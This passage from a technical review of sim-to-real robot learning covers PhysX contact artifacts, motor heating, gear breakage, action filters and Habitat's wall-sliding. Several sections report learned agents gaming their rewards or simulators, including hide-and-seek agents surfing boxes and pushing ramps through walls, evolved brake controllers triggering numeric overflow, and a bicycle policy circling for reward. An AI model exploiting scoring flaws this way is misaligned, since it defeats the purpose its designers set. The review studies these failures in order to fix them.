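The flags vary a lot in reliability. When the task was placing a can in a basket, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events to be physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult normal cases. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the checked flags were real faults, but the program missed only one fault in 200 unflagged episodes. So it works well as a filter, but its raw counts can be far too high.

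#### A contact that did not exist

Most of the evidence comes from RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Zhou and colleagues ran a policy called LingBot-VA on all of them. A contact artifact appeared in 40 of its 44 failures on five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, but in only 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks.

In one episode, the policy placed a can in the basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step, although the robot wasn't touching it.

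The cause was one number in PhysX 5.3.1. The engine builds objects like the can and the basket from small convex pieces, and looks for the closest points of two pieces by constructing triangles and narrowing the search. It rejects a triangle as too small to use if

$$\left|\vec{ab} \times \vec{ac}\right|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

where the two vectors are sides of the triangle, measured in metres. This threshold is the same whatever the size of the objects, and it is too high for thin walls. Even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres fails the test.

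When PhysX rejects a triangle that the search needs, the search ends early with the wrong points. PhysX may then measure from the far side of a piece and report the gap plus the piece's thickness as an overlap. It removes this false overlap in one step, which throws the can.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. To test whether this was enough, the team took 20 false contacts and four real ones from the recordings and ran them through the contact code on its own. The code reported all 24 contacts with the old threshold and only the four real ones with the new threshold. The team then changed the threshold in the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations 60 times on each of two tasks. The number of demonstrations with an artifact fell from 18 to one for the can and from six to none for stacking bowls. Upgrading PhysX may not be simple, though, because recent releases of SAPIEN,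 the simulation package that RoboTwin uses, still include version 5.3.1.

#### Replaying an episode with one change

A fault in a failed episode may not have caused the failure. To test whether it did, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the scene and replayed the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduced every episode exactly. They could not start from a saved mid-episode state because PhysX does not fully restore its contact calculations, and the replayed motion then drifts by up to several centimetres.

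They then changed one parameter a tenth of a second before the first artifact. Changing it from the start would have been misleading, because that also prevented failures that contained no artifact. Of 21 failed attempts to place the can, 18 succeeded when they limited the separation speed to one metre per second. Fourteen succeeded when the can was ten times heavier, and 12 succeeded when the engine used more solver iterations to refine each contact calculation.

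For their main estimate, the team applied the limit only to the thrown object and only for 0.3 seconds. In these replays, ten of the 19 successes with an ejection became failures, and 21 of the 40 failures with an artifact became successes. As a control, the team applied the same limit in 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

#### Deep overlaps stay dangerous

In a separate stress test without a robot or policy, the team put the can inside the basket in 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap between the two, and let go.

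| Engine and setting | Can thrown out of position | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
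| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, so extra computation can make this kind of error worse. With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed also rose with the depth of the overlap, from 0.13 metres per second for overlaps below ten millimetres to 9.4 for deeper ones. The PhysX documentation, as quoted in the forum question *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, says that the contact force should increase smoothly as penetration increases. The result may be consistent with this, since shallow contacts do seem to push objects apart slowly.

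Lowering the threshold in the collision code doesn't help when objects really do overlap. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX and sank 32 millimetres into it. The light cube shot out at 63 metres per second, nearly five times the highest speed any object in the scene could have reached by falling. The same happened with the lower threshold. MuJoCo showed no such error in this scene. A policy that can press a heavy arm onto a light object might be able to produce similar overlaps, but the audit did not test this.

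#### Objects that stick to the gripper

On RoboLab, some objects stayed attached to a gripper after it had opened. Zhou and colleagues flagged an episode if the object was touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened and still moved at least ten centimetres with them. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes and inspected 20 of those. In ten, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. This has a different cause from the can problem, and they haven't fixed it.

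It looks like a policy could use this error, for example by carrying an object without gripping it properly. So far the error seems to have been mostly a hindrance, since an object stuck to the gripper is hard to put down, and only five of the 179 flagged episodes succeeded.

The audit also found that an object was partly inside the floor or table in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 starting positions. MuJoCo pushed these objects out before the policy issued its first command. No policy could cause this error, and it barely affected the results. One policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes with such a start and 94.8% of the others.

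#### What the audit says about exploits

SimuGuard examined finished policies and doesn't show that any of them had learned to use a simulator error. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, also produced artifacts. They failed on 22 starting scenes for the can task, and 16 of these failures contained an artifact. With the separation speed limited, the demonstrations succeeded in 13 of those 16 scenes.

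Most of the artifacts hurt the policy's performance, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning in this engine would more likely adapt to them, by keeping objects away from thin walls, than exploit them. The lucky bounces would become an exploit only if a policy learned to produce them reliably.

Consistent with this, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 in the repaired engine, and none of its new attempts contained an artifact. A second policy, HyVLA, also improved, from 269 to 290 successes out of 300.

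The repair also changed which policies looked best. Zhou and colleagues compared five policies in the original and repaired simulators, then fine-tuned each on real demonstrations and tested it 30 times on a two-armed robot. The original simulator ranked HyVLA first, but HyVLA came fourth on the robot. The repaired simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the robot tests, apart from a tie for first place. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because only four successes separated the top four policies on the robot.

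### Exploits that policies have learned

The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment, trained in MuJoCo, learned to ride on boxes, which is one of the clearest examples of a learned exploit. They could do this only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. A real robot standing on a box can't move itself and the box this way, because it has nothing outside the box to push against.

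The hiders exploited a different error. According to the researchers' account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the playing area at just the right angle until the ramps went through the wall, leaving the seekers with none to climb over the barricades. This depended on MuJoCo's contact physics, which allows some overlap between objects, although the account doesn't say exactly how the ramps got through. Nobody tried either trick on hardware because the agents were simple game characters with no physical counterpart.

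Contact errors can also push a body directly. In Sims's simulator, creatures evolving to jump learned to knock the corners of two body parts together. Lehman and colleagues report that this set off a bug in the collision code, which threw the creatures into the air.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed, or became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded a force of zero. The simulated landings therefore looked perfectly gentle. These solutions also stayed in simulation, but engineers who trusted the score could have subjected a real aircraft to an enormous force.

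#### The Open Ant on hardware

Of the simulator exploits described here, researchers compared only the Open Ant's jittering with a physical robot. Lupu and colleagues describe the behaviour as *bang-bang control*, in which commands jump back and forth between extremes. They don't say how many policies did this or how far the real robot moved.

The test used to correct the contact settings requires only rapid back-and-forth motor commands, not a trained policy. The paper doesn't explain why the simulated robot slid. The vibration may have kept lifting the feet slightly, which makes them slip more easily in MuJoCo's contact model, but this is only a guess.

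The team also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, with a time constant of 0.12 seconds. If we treat this as a simple filter, a smooth command that oscillates four times a second reaches the joint at about a third of its original amplitude. Jittering would therefore have been less useful even with the old contact settings. Ten policies were later able to walk on the real robot, but we can't tell how much each change contributed.

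#### Cases that look similar

A policy can move strangely without exploiting a physics error. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of moving, including ones in which its feet rarely touched the ground. They removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. According to Dharna and colleagues, the humanoid immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

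This gait has no reported hardware trial. A real humanoid might be able to move like that, probably with a lot of damage to its hips, or the simulated floor might have been too slippery. Nobody appears to have rerun the policy with different friction. Without that test, the missing rule is enough to explain the behaviour.

A controller can also strain a real machine while doing what it is rewarded for. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Martin Riedmiller, who worked on using reinforcement learning to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. The strategy worked on the real reactor, so the problem was the controller's lack of information about the strain rather than a simulator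 exploit.

Lupu and colleagues point out that training directly on hardware avoids simulator exploits, because there is no simulated approximation to get wrong. Other kinds of shortcut remain possible. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly without generating one. It acted as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers that happened to look stable during the two-millisecond test.

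## How do transferred policies overheat motors, wear gears and waste energy?

Most of the physics-engine exploits described so far never left the simulator, but simplified motor models have led to damage on real robots. A policy trained with ideal motors may command torques that a real motor can't deliver, or can deliver only by overheating. Some of these policies depend on a simulator error. In many other cases, training didn't penalize heat, current or broken gears.

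### What a simple motor model leaves out

The simplest simulated motor takes the torque from the proportional-derivative rule, cuts it off at a fixed maximum and applies it immediately. Some teams use a neural network trained on recordings of the real motor instead. A real actuator differs from the simple model in several ways:

| Effect | What happens in a real actuator | What a policy trained without it may do |
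|---|---|---|
| Delay | A command takes effect some milliseconds late | Correct too late and oscillate |
| Backlash | Gear teeth have some slack, so the joint pauses when the motor reverses | Rattle the gears by reversing often |
| Rotor inertia | The motor must also accelerate its own rotor, and a 10:1 gearbox makes that inertia 100 times larger at the joint | Command reversals that the joint can't follow |
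| Torque limit | The available torque falls as the motor spins faster | Rely on a strong push at high speed |
| Battery sag | The voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current | Jump with power that the battery can't supply |
| Heat | The windings warm up, and the motor eventually shuts down | Choose a gait that the robot can't keep up |
| Wear | Impacts and reversals damage the gear teeth | Land hard |

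A motor's torque limit falls as it spins faster because the spinning generates a voltage that opposes the battery. This leaves less voltage to drive current through the windings, and torque depends on current. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a simulator omits this effect. The robot was a single leg weighing 12.45 kilograms, with a knee, an ankle and a flat foot, and its task was a front flip.

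One policy, trained with fixed torque and speed limits for each motor, completed the flip in simulation. When the team ran it with the realistic limit, the robot landed before it had finished rotating. The motors produced too little torque at take-off, when the knee and ankle straighten quickly, and just afterwards, when the knee folds to make the body spin faster.

This is close to a full repair test, and it shows that the policy depended on torque the motors could not produce. Kang and colleagues call this exploitation. But a new policy trained with the realistic limit also completed the flip, both in simulation and on the robot, so the impossible torque may not have added much reward. The team did not compare the two policies' total rewards and tried only the new policy on hardware.

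Slow movements don't reveal this error. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) counted how many torque commands exceeded the realistic limit during training. Almost none did while the robot was learning to move slowly, but the number rose with the commanded speed.

Battery sag affects all the motors at once. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. In their battery model, the voltage moves towards the following value with a time constant of a tenth of a second:

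$$V = 51 - 0.0375 \sum_j |\tau_j|$$

The model adds up the torques of all the joints in newton-metres and doesn't let the voltage fall below 30 volts. Each motor's maximum torque and top speed shrink in proportion to the voltage. During a real jump, the robot's mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kilowatts and the battery fell to 34.7 volts. According to the model, this cut the motors' maximum torque and top speed to about two thirds of normal when the robot needed them most.

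Before the team added this model, the jump drew so much current that the voltage fell too low to keep the robot running (a brownout). The team then included the voltage sag in training and penalized voltages below 40 volts. The robot did not brown out in any later hardware trial, and it completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. The original jump was probably an exploit, since it relied on power that existed only in simulation, but Ongan and colleagues do not report rerunning the old policy with the sag included.

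### Why training favours extreme commands

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why training often produces bang-bang control like that of the jittering Open Ant policies. The explanation does not depend on simulator errors.

Consider a single motor command a between −1 and 1. The robot's state s changes at a rate of f(s) + g(s)a, and the policy earns r(s) − c(a) at each moment, where c is whatever the reward charges for using the motor. A result from control theory, *Pontryagin's maximum principle*, says that the best command at each moment is the one that maximizes

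$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p\,\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

Here p is the amount by which a small change in the state would raise later reward. Only two terms contain the command, so the policy just has to maximize ka − c(a), where k = p g(s) is the benefit of pushing a little harder. The answer depends on the cost:

| Cost of a command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | Full power in one direction or the other, however small k is |
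| Proportional to its size | Nothing while k is between −1 and 1, and otherwise full power |
| Proportional to its square | k/2, up to the limit |

Without a penalty on the action a, the reward from pushing is ka, a straight line that is highest at one end of the action's range. Even a tiny benefit from pushing therefore makes full power the best choice. Adding a squared penalty keeps the best push small when the benefit is small.

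The derivation assumes continuous time and no randomness, so Seyde and colleagues also tested the idea with four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks. Policies that could choose only the two extremes did about as well as the usual ones on most tasks. Ordinary policies, which could choose any value in between, also drifted to the extremes, especially when they controlled a simulated walker or a four-legged robot. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, and the reward penalized commands. The ordinary policy used extreme commands for the swing and very small ones for balancing.

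Bang-bang control can therefore be optimal when the reward doesn't penalize effort, so it is not in itself a simulator exploit. An accurate motor model would not remove it unless heat or wear eventually reduced the policy's reward.

Penalizing effort also has drawbacks. When rewards were rare and commands were penalized, ordinary policies learned to save effort and never found the reward, while the bang-bang policies still solved the tasks. On the four-legged robot, the penalties reduced performance as measured by the original reward.

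The same team added sensor delays and noise to the simulated tasks, and the bang-bang policies performed about as well as the others. The team suggests that the robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps in the commands. In a simulator that doesn't model motor heat, this smoothing makes rapid switching look harmless.

### Heat grows with the square of torque

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. If R is the electrical resistance and k_t is the torque per ampere, the heating power is

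$$P = I^2 R = \frac{R}{k_t^2}\,\tau^2$$

Suppose a joint needs a steady 2 newton-metres to hold up a leg. The torque squared is 4. Now suppose the policy adds a square wave of plus or minus 6 newton-metres, so that the torque switches between 8 and −4. The average is still 2, but the average of the squares is

$$\frac{8^2 + (-4)^2}{2} = \frac{64 + 16}{2} = 40$$

The switching torque produces ten times as much heat in the motor as a steady torque with the same average. If the steady torque would eventually warm the motor by 6 °C, the switching torque would warm it by about 60 °C. The real figure would be somewhat higher because winding resistance rises with temperature.

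The switching frequency does not appear in this calculation, so very fast switching produces as much heat as slow switching. It moves the joint much less, however, because the torque reverses before the leg has moved far. A robot can therefore look steady while its motors overheat.

#### The quadrotor experiment

Around 2019, Koch and colleagues at Boston University developed Neuroflight, which trained neural networks in simulation to control how fast a four-rotor racing drone rotates. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of dozens of these networks was controllable on the real drone. Its motor commands still oscillated, most strongly at around 330 times a second, even though the reward penalized sudden changes in the commands. The oscillation heated the motors and drained the battery.

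In a second paper, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, added two penalties directly to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{smooth}} = J - \lambda_T L_T - \lambda_S L_S$$

$$L_T = \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert, \qquad L_S = \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \right\rVert$$

The temporal penalty, L_T, is the difference between the command in one state and the command in the next, so it discourages commands that change quickly. The spatial penalty, L_S, compares the command for a state with the command for the same state after a little random noise is added. It keeps small sensor errors from causing large changes in the command. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

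The team then flew the drone with several controllers:

| Controller | Average current (A) | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Tracking error in simulation (degrees/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.07 | 5.01 | 11.41 |
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 | 7.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.59 | 7.82 | 11.36 |
| Spatial penalty only | 4.59 | 14.85 | 16.66 |
| Both penalties | 4.86 | 9.28 | 9.26 |

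Neuroflight drew almost three times as much current as the conventional controller and was no more accurate in flight. Using both penalties cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight but nearly doubled the tracking error. Mysore and colleagues considered errors below 10 degrees per second acceptable. The spatial penalty alone reduced current slightly more but made the drone much less accurate.

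The figures for the smoothed policies are averages over ten training runs, while the Neuroflight figure comes from its single best controller, so the comparison does not favor the new method. But the team also simplified the reward, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because many teams routinely penalize abrupt commands. For example, *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (Yu and Lee, 2025) uses temporal and spatial penalties and a third penalty on the size of the command.

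Mysore and colleagues suspect that the Neuroflight controller had adapted too closely to the simulated drone, but their measurements suggest that much of the problem existed before the transfer. They calculated a roughness score that gives more weight to faster oscillations. Neuroflight scored 3.23 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, compared with 0.29 and 0.4 for the conventional controller. It was therefore already eleven times rougher in simulation, although the companion paper describes its simulated control as smooth. The reward favoured low motor commands on average, but no term in it measured current. The problem looks more like an omission in the reward, made worse by the transfer, than an exploit of the simulator, though nobody ran the repair test.

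### Why a filter can make things worse

A filter can smooth a policy's commands before they reach the motors, without changing the policy itself. Filters often work well with conventional controllers, but they change how the robot responds to commands. If a policy was trained without the filter, its training did not include that response.

Mysore and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a very simple task, in which a number has to reach a goal and each command is added directly to the number. The ideal command equals the remaining error, which then disappears in one step. Now suppose a filter delays each command by one step. If e is the error,

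$$e_{t+1} = e_t - e_{t-1}$$

Starting from 1, the error goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats, because the policy keeps correcting an error that an earlier command is about to remove. With a delay of two steps, the oscillation grows by about 15% per step.

Some filters do less harm. An exponential moving average mixes each new command with the previous ones, so part of the new command takes effect immediately. In the same calculation, the error overshoots and then settles. The team's tests with a trained neural network showed a similar pattern. A moving average and a median filter caused slight overshoot and oscillation, while a finite impulse response filter, which combines a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control.

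Training with the filter in place is a possible solution, but the policy then needs access to its recent commands, because they affect what happens next. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this on simple tasks, but not on the drone.

A filter can still be useful. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes Disney's walking robot version of the snowman from *Frozen*. Its policy issues 50 commands a second. Software interpolates these to 600 a second, and a filter then suppresses oscillations faster than 37.5 per second. Since 50 commands a second can't represent oscillations faster than 25 per second, the filter mainly smooths the transitions between commands. The policy also receives its two previous commands as input, so Olaf is only a weak counterexample to the drone result.

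### Two reasons why robots repeat themselves

The calculation for a delayed command also applies to delays in a real robot's electronics or communications. If the simulator leaves out these delays, a policy that settled at its target in training may oscillate around it on hardware.

*Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a policy, trained in simulation, that set a robot's joint torques directly 200 times a second to move its foot along a path. When the torques stayed constant for the five milliseconds between updates, the real robot vibrated too much to be usable. The researchers then used a linear approximation of the policy network to adjust the torques 40,000 times a second between updates. This stabilized the robot, which suggests that holding the torques constant had caused the vibration.

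A policy that oscillates only on the real robot earned no reward for oscillating in training. The oscillation is therefore normally an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the robot, unless the delay missing from the simulator also raised the policy's training score.

Robots can also go in circles because the reward function favours it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and the bicycle rode in circles near the start. Suppose the policy gets one point for each metre it moves closer, and each lap takes it 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres farther away. Every lap then adds 20 points, but the total would be zero if the policy also lost a point for each metre it moved away. A real bicycle would have received the same reward for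 circling, so the behaviour did not require an error in the simulated physics.

Kang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their flipping robot, which failed at first because of two badly chosen rewards. When they rewarded the rotation speed of its thigh, the policy quickly bent and straightened the knee. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the robot never left the ground because the thigh and calf were turning in opposite directions. Rewarding angular momentum got the robot into the air, but it kept its leg extended and turned too slowly to complete the flip. When the team instead rewarded the average rotation speed of the whole body, the policy learned to fold the leg in mid-air and completed the flip.

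### Heat that builds up over minutes

A motor can overheat even when the policy sends smooth commands, because a steady gait can still overload one joint. The heat may take many minutes to build up, but training episodes usually last only seconds, which is too short to include the overheating.

#### Olaf's neck

Olaf has a large, heavy head on a slim neck with small motors, all under a costume that traps heat. Müller and colleagues describe the temperature T of a neck motor with the equation

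$$\dot{T} = -\alpha\,(T - T_{\text{ambient}}) + \beta\,\tau^2$$

The first term is cooling, which speeds up as the motor gets hotter than its surroundings, and the second is heating from torque. Fitting the equation to 20 minutes of recordings gave α = 0.038, β = 0.377 and an ambient temperature of 43.94 °C. Over ten minutes of new motion, the predictions were off by an average of 1.87 °C.

Under constant torque, the motor stops warming when the two terms cancel:

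$$T_{\text{final}} = T_{\text{ambient}} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\tau^2$$

With the fitted values, a torque of about 1.9 newton-metres heats the motor to 80 °C, the limit the team set. About a quarter more torque, 2.4 newton-metres, heats it to 100 °C, which could damage it.

The team gave the policy the motor temperatures as input and penalized it whenever it broke this rule:

$$-\dot{T} + \gamma\,(80 - T) \ge 0$$

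A cool motor is allowed to warm quickly, but the allowed rate falls as its temperature approaches 80 °C. At 80 °C the motor must stop warming, and above that it must cool. Temperature changes slowly, but its rate of change responds to torque immediately, so the policy gets useful feedback from each command.

The value of γ must be low enough that the motor can cool as fast as the rule requires. The team considered temperatures only up to 85 °C. At that temperature, an unpowered motor cools at a rate of 0.038 × (85 − 43.94), or 1.56, and the rule requires a rate of 5γ. The team therefore used the largest possible γ, 0.312.

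To test the penalty, they made Olaf look upwards while slowly turning its head from side to side. Without the penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, so the team stopped the experiment to protect it. With the penalty, Olaf performed the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. The policy used less torque from the start and tracked the motion only slightly worse. As the motor neared its temperature limit, the policy also moved the head towards a more level position, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards. By the end, the average joint tracking error was 0.14 radians, or about eight degrees.

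#### Walking until the battery is empty

In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, which carried three kilograms at a metre per second. With an ordinary policy, the front left knee motor overheated after about seven minutes and the robot stopped. With the heat penalty, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. The motors started at different temperatures in the two trials, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

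In simulation, the new policy held the robot's body higher and tilted it more. This changed the leg angles so that the legs could support the robot with less torque. The robot also stepped more often.

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) keeps the ordinary walking policy and trains a second one to adjust its commands when a motor is at risk of overheating. Its heat model also includes friction and the constant heat from the motor's electronics.

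Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually makes it about 20 degrees hotter. Current temperature is therefore a poor training signal, so they base the penalty on the predicted final temperature. Their model tracks the heat flowing between the 12 motors, the body and the air. It uses the squared torques and joint speeds, averaged over about a second, to calculate where every temperature would settle if the robot kept walking the same way.

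The penalty depends mostly on the hottest motors, because a single overheated motor shuts the robot down. An energy-saving gait can still fail if most of its heat ends up in one joint. The policy receives no temperatures as input.

They tested it on a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, with a five-kilogram load. The ordinary policy overheated a motor after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. The new policy kept the robot walking for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres, until the battery was empty, even though the room was four degrees warmer. When the robot walked a factory route with stairs and ramps, carrying no load, the new policy increased the distance from 6.2 to 11.2 kilometres.

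In the team's model, air cools a robot more when it moves faster, so a policy could have lowered its penalty by walking faster than instructed. To prevent this, the team calculated cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

The ordinary policy overheated the motor because its reward didn't account for later heat, not because it exploited a simulator error. Its training episodes lasted a few seconds, and the motor took 19 minutes to overheat. Even a perfect heat model would have left its training score almost unchanged, because no simulated motor would have had time to shut down.

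#### Humanoids

Overheating can also make a robot fall. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 that its team entered in the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. In early runs, the robot's built-in protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The team then penalized the squared torque of the joints that swing the legs forward, added metal plates to carry heat away, and slowed the robot down when its motor electronics got too hot.

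The G1 finished seventh of 35 in the 1,500 metres, in 7 minutes and 44 seconds. Its hottest motor electronics reached 119 °C, 11 degrees below the protection threshold. The team combined all three measures, so it is not clear how much the torque penalty contributed. They left temperature out of the reward because they thought it too hard to simulate.

Ongan and colleagues used a cruder model of motor heating for their monkey-bar robot, whose shoulders and elbows work close to their limits for several swings. Each of these joints has a counter that rises with torque and slowly drains. Any sustained load of at least a fifth of the motor's maximum torque eventually fills the counter, and training penalizes the policy once a counter passes 80%. The counter rises in proportion to torque, not its square, so it probably underestimates the heat from short peaks. The team set the counter's parameters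 using real motor failures.

### Broken gears

Gradual wear is hard to measure, and the clearest evidence of gear damage comes from sudden breakages. Kang and colleagues' robot completed its first front flip on hardware, but the landing on its second attempt broke the sun gear (the central gear of a planetary gearbox) in its ankle. Training had already penalized hard contacts, but the ankle's linkage redistributes impact forces, so a softer foot landing does not always reduce the load on the gear.

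The team then calculated the load that each simulated impact put on the joints and penalized high peaks. The reward for a flip could still outweigh the penalty for a brief overload, so when the load passed a critical level, the simulator ended the attempt with a probability of 50%, to imitate a broken robot. Ending every such attempt might have prevented the policy from learning to flip.

The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest of it, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without a failure. This comparison is based on a single broken gear, which the first flip may already have weakened. The lower load is better evidence that the penalty worked.

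The hard landings seem to result from an omission in the training setup. Simulated gears can't break, so nothing discouraged hard landings, but there is no evidence that landing flat earned more reward than rolling. To find out whether it did, the team would have had to rerun the old policy with the overload rule in place.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar damage in small humanoids that learned to play football. Fast walking and hard kicks put too much stress on the knees and broke their gears. The researchers penalized torque peaks above five newton-metres, calculated from the forces in the simulated joints, and breakages became rare. They give no breakage figures from before or after this change.

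Softer steps may also reduce wear. Müller and colleagues wanted Olaf to walk more quietly, so they penalized sudden changes in the vertical speed of its feet. The average sound level over a five-minute run fell by 13.5 decibels. They expect the softer steps to make the robot last longer but have not measured this. They capped the penalty because the physics engine can produce large jumps in speed when a foot touches the ground, which could have destabilized training.

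## Why do some robots drive into obstacles or press too hard?

In many navigation simulators, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it instead of stopping. Policies trained there can learn to steer into walls, because sliding is quicker than turning. Similarly, in simulated assembly, a policy can sometimes push one solid part through another. Real robots also hit things because an object isn't quite in its expected position.

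### Sliding along walls

The best-known case comes from Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot drives through 3D scans of real buildings. Kadian and colleagues studied a task in which the robot is given the direction and distance of a goal and must reach it using a camera. The robot can turn left or right by 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

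Researchers usually also score how direct the route was. The standard measure is *success weighted by path length*, or SPL, which Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, define as

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\, l_i)}$$

For each run i, S is one if the robot succeeded and zero if it failed, l is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that succeeds after driving ten metres when the shortest route is eight scores 0.8.

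Sliding could make p too small:

1. The robot is touching an obstacle, and the policy commands it to move forward.
2. Habitat finds the way blocked and moves the robot along the obstacle's surface instead.
3. The slide carries the robot around a corner.
4. Habitat measures the straight line between the robot's old and new positions, and this line passes through the obstacle.

Suppose the robot slides 15 centimetres along one side of a cabinet and 10 centimetres along the next. It has travelled 25 centimetres, but the straight line from its starting point to its end point is only 18 centimetres and cuts through the cabinet's corner. Kadian and colleagues found that the recorded route could even be shorter than the shortest route a real robot could take. The formula caps the score at one, but the shorter recorded distance can still make up for detours elsewhere.

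The simulator therefore simulated the robot's movement and measured the distance incorrectly. Making the robot stop on contact fixes both errors, because every movement is then a straight line through free space.

Sliding was a deliberate design choice. Many simulators borrow it from video games, where it makes characters easier for players to steer. A real robot might also scrape along a wall after hitting it at a shallow angle. But the LoCoBot, the small wheeled robot in this study, has bump sensors that stop it on contact, and Habitat didn't simulate this safety mechanism.

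### How well did Habitat predict the real robot?

The team set up a test room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles in three layouts. They scanned each layout and loaded it into the Habitat simulator, so that they could run the same policies on the same routes in simulation and on the robot. Nine policies drove five routes in each layout, three times each, which made 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the team allowed at most 40 collisions per run to protect the robot.

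To compare the two sets of results, they defined the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over all nine policies. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near one means that policies with higher simulated scores also do better on the robot, and a value near zero means that the simulated scores don't help to predict which policy will do better. Researchers have other measures for this, including rank correlation.

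With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the SRCC was only 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The small differences between their simulated scores were therefore weak evidence of which policy was better.

The team then changed the simulator and retested the same policies without retraining them. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error, which raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The number of policy pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five, out of 36.

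The value of 0.844 is probably a little optimistic, because the team picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room. With so few policies, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. The result also depended on the scan, since removing 5% of the triangles that made up the virtual room lowered the SRCC by 23%.

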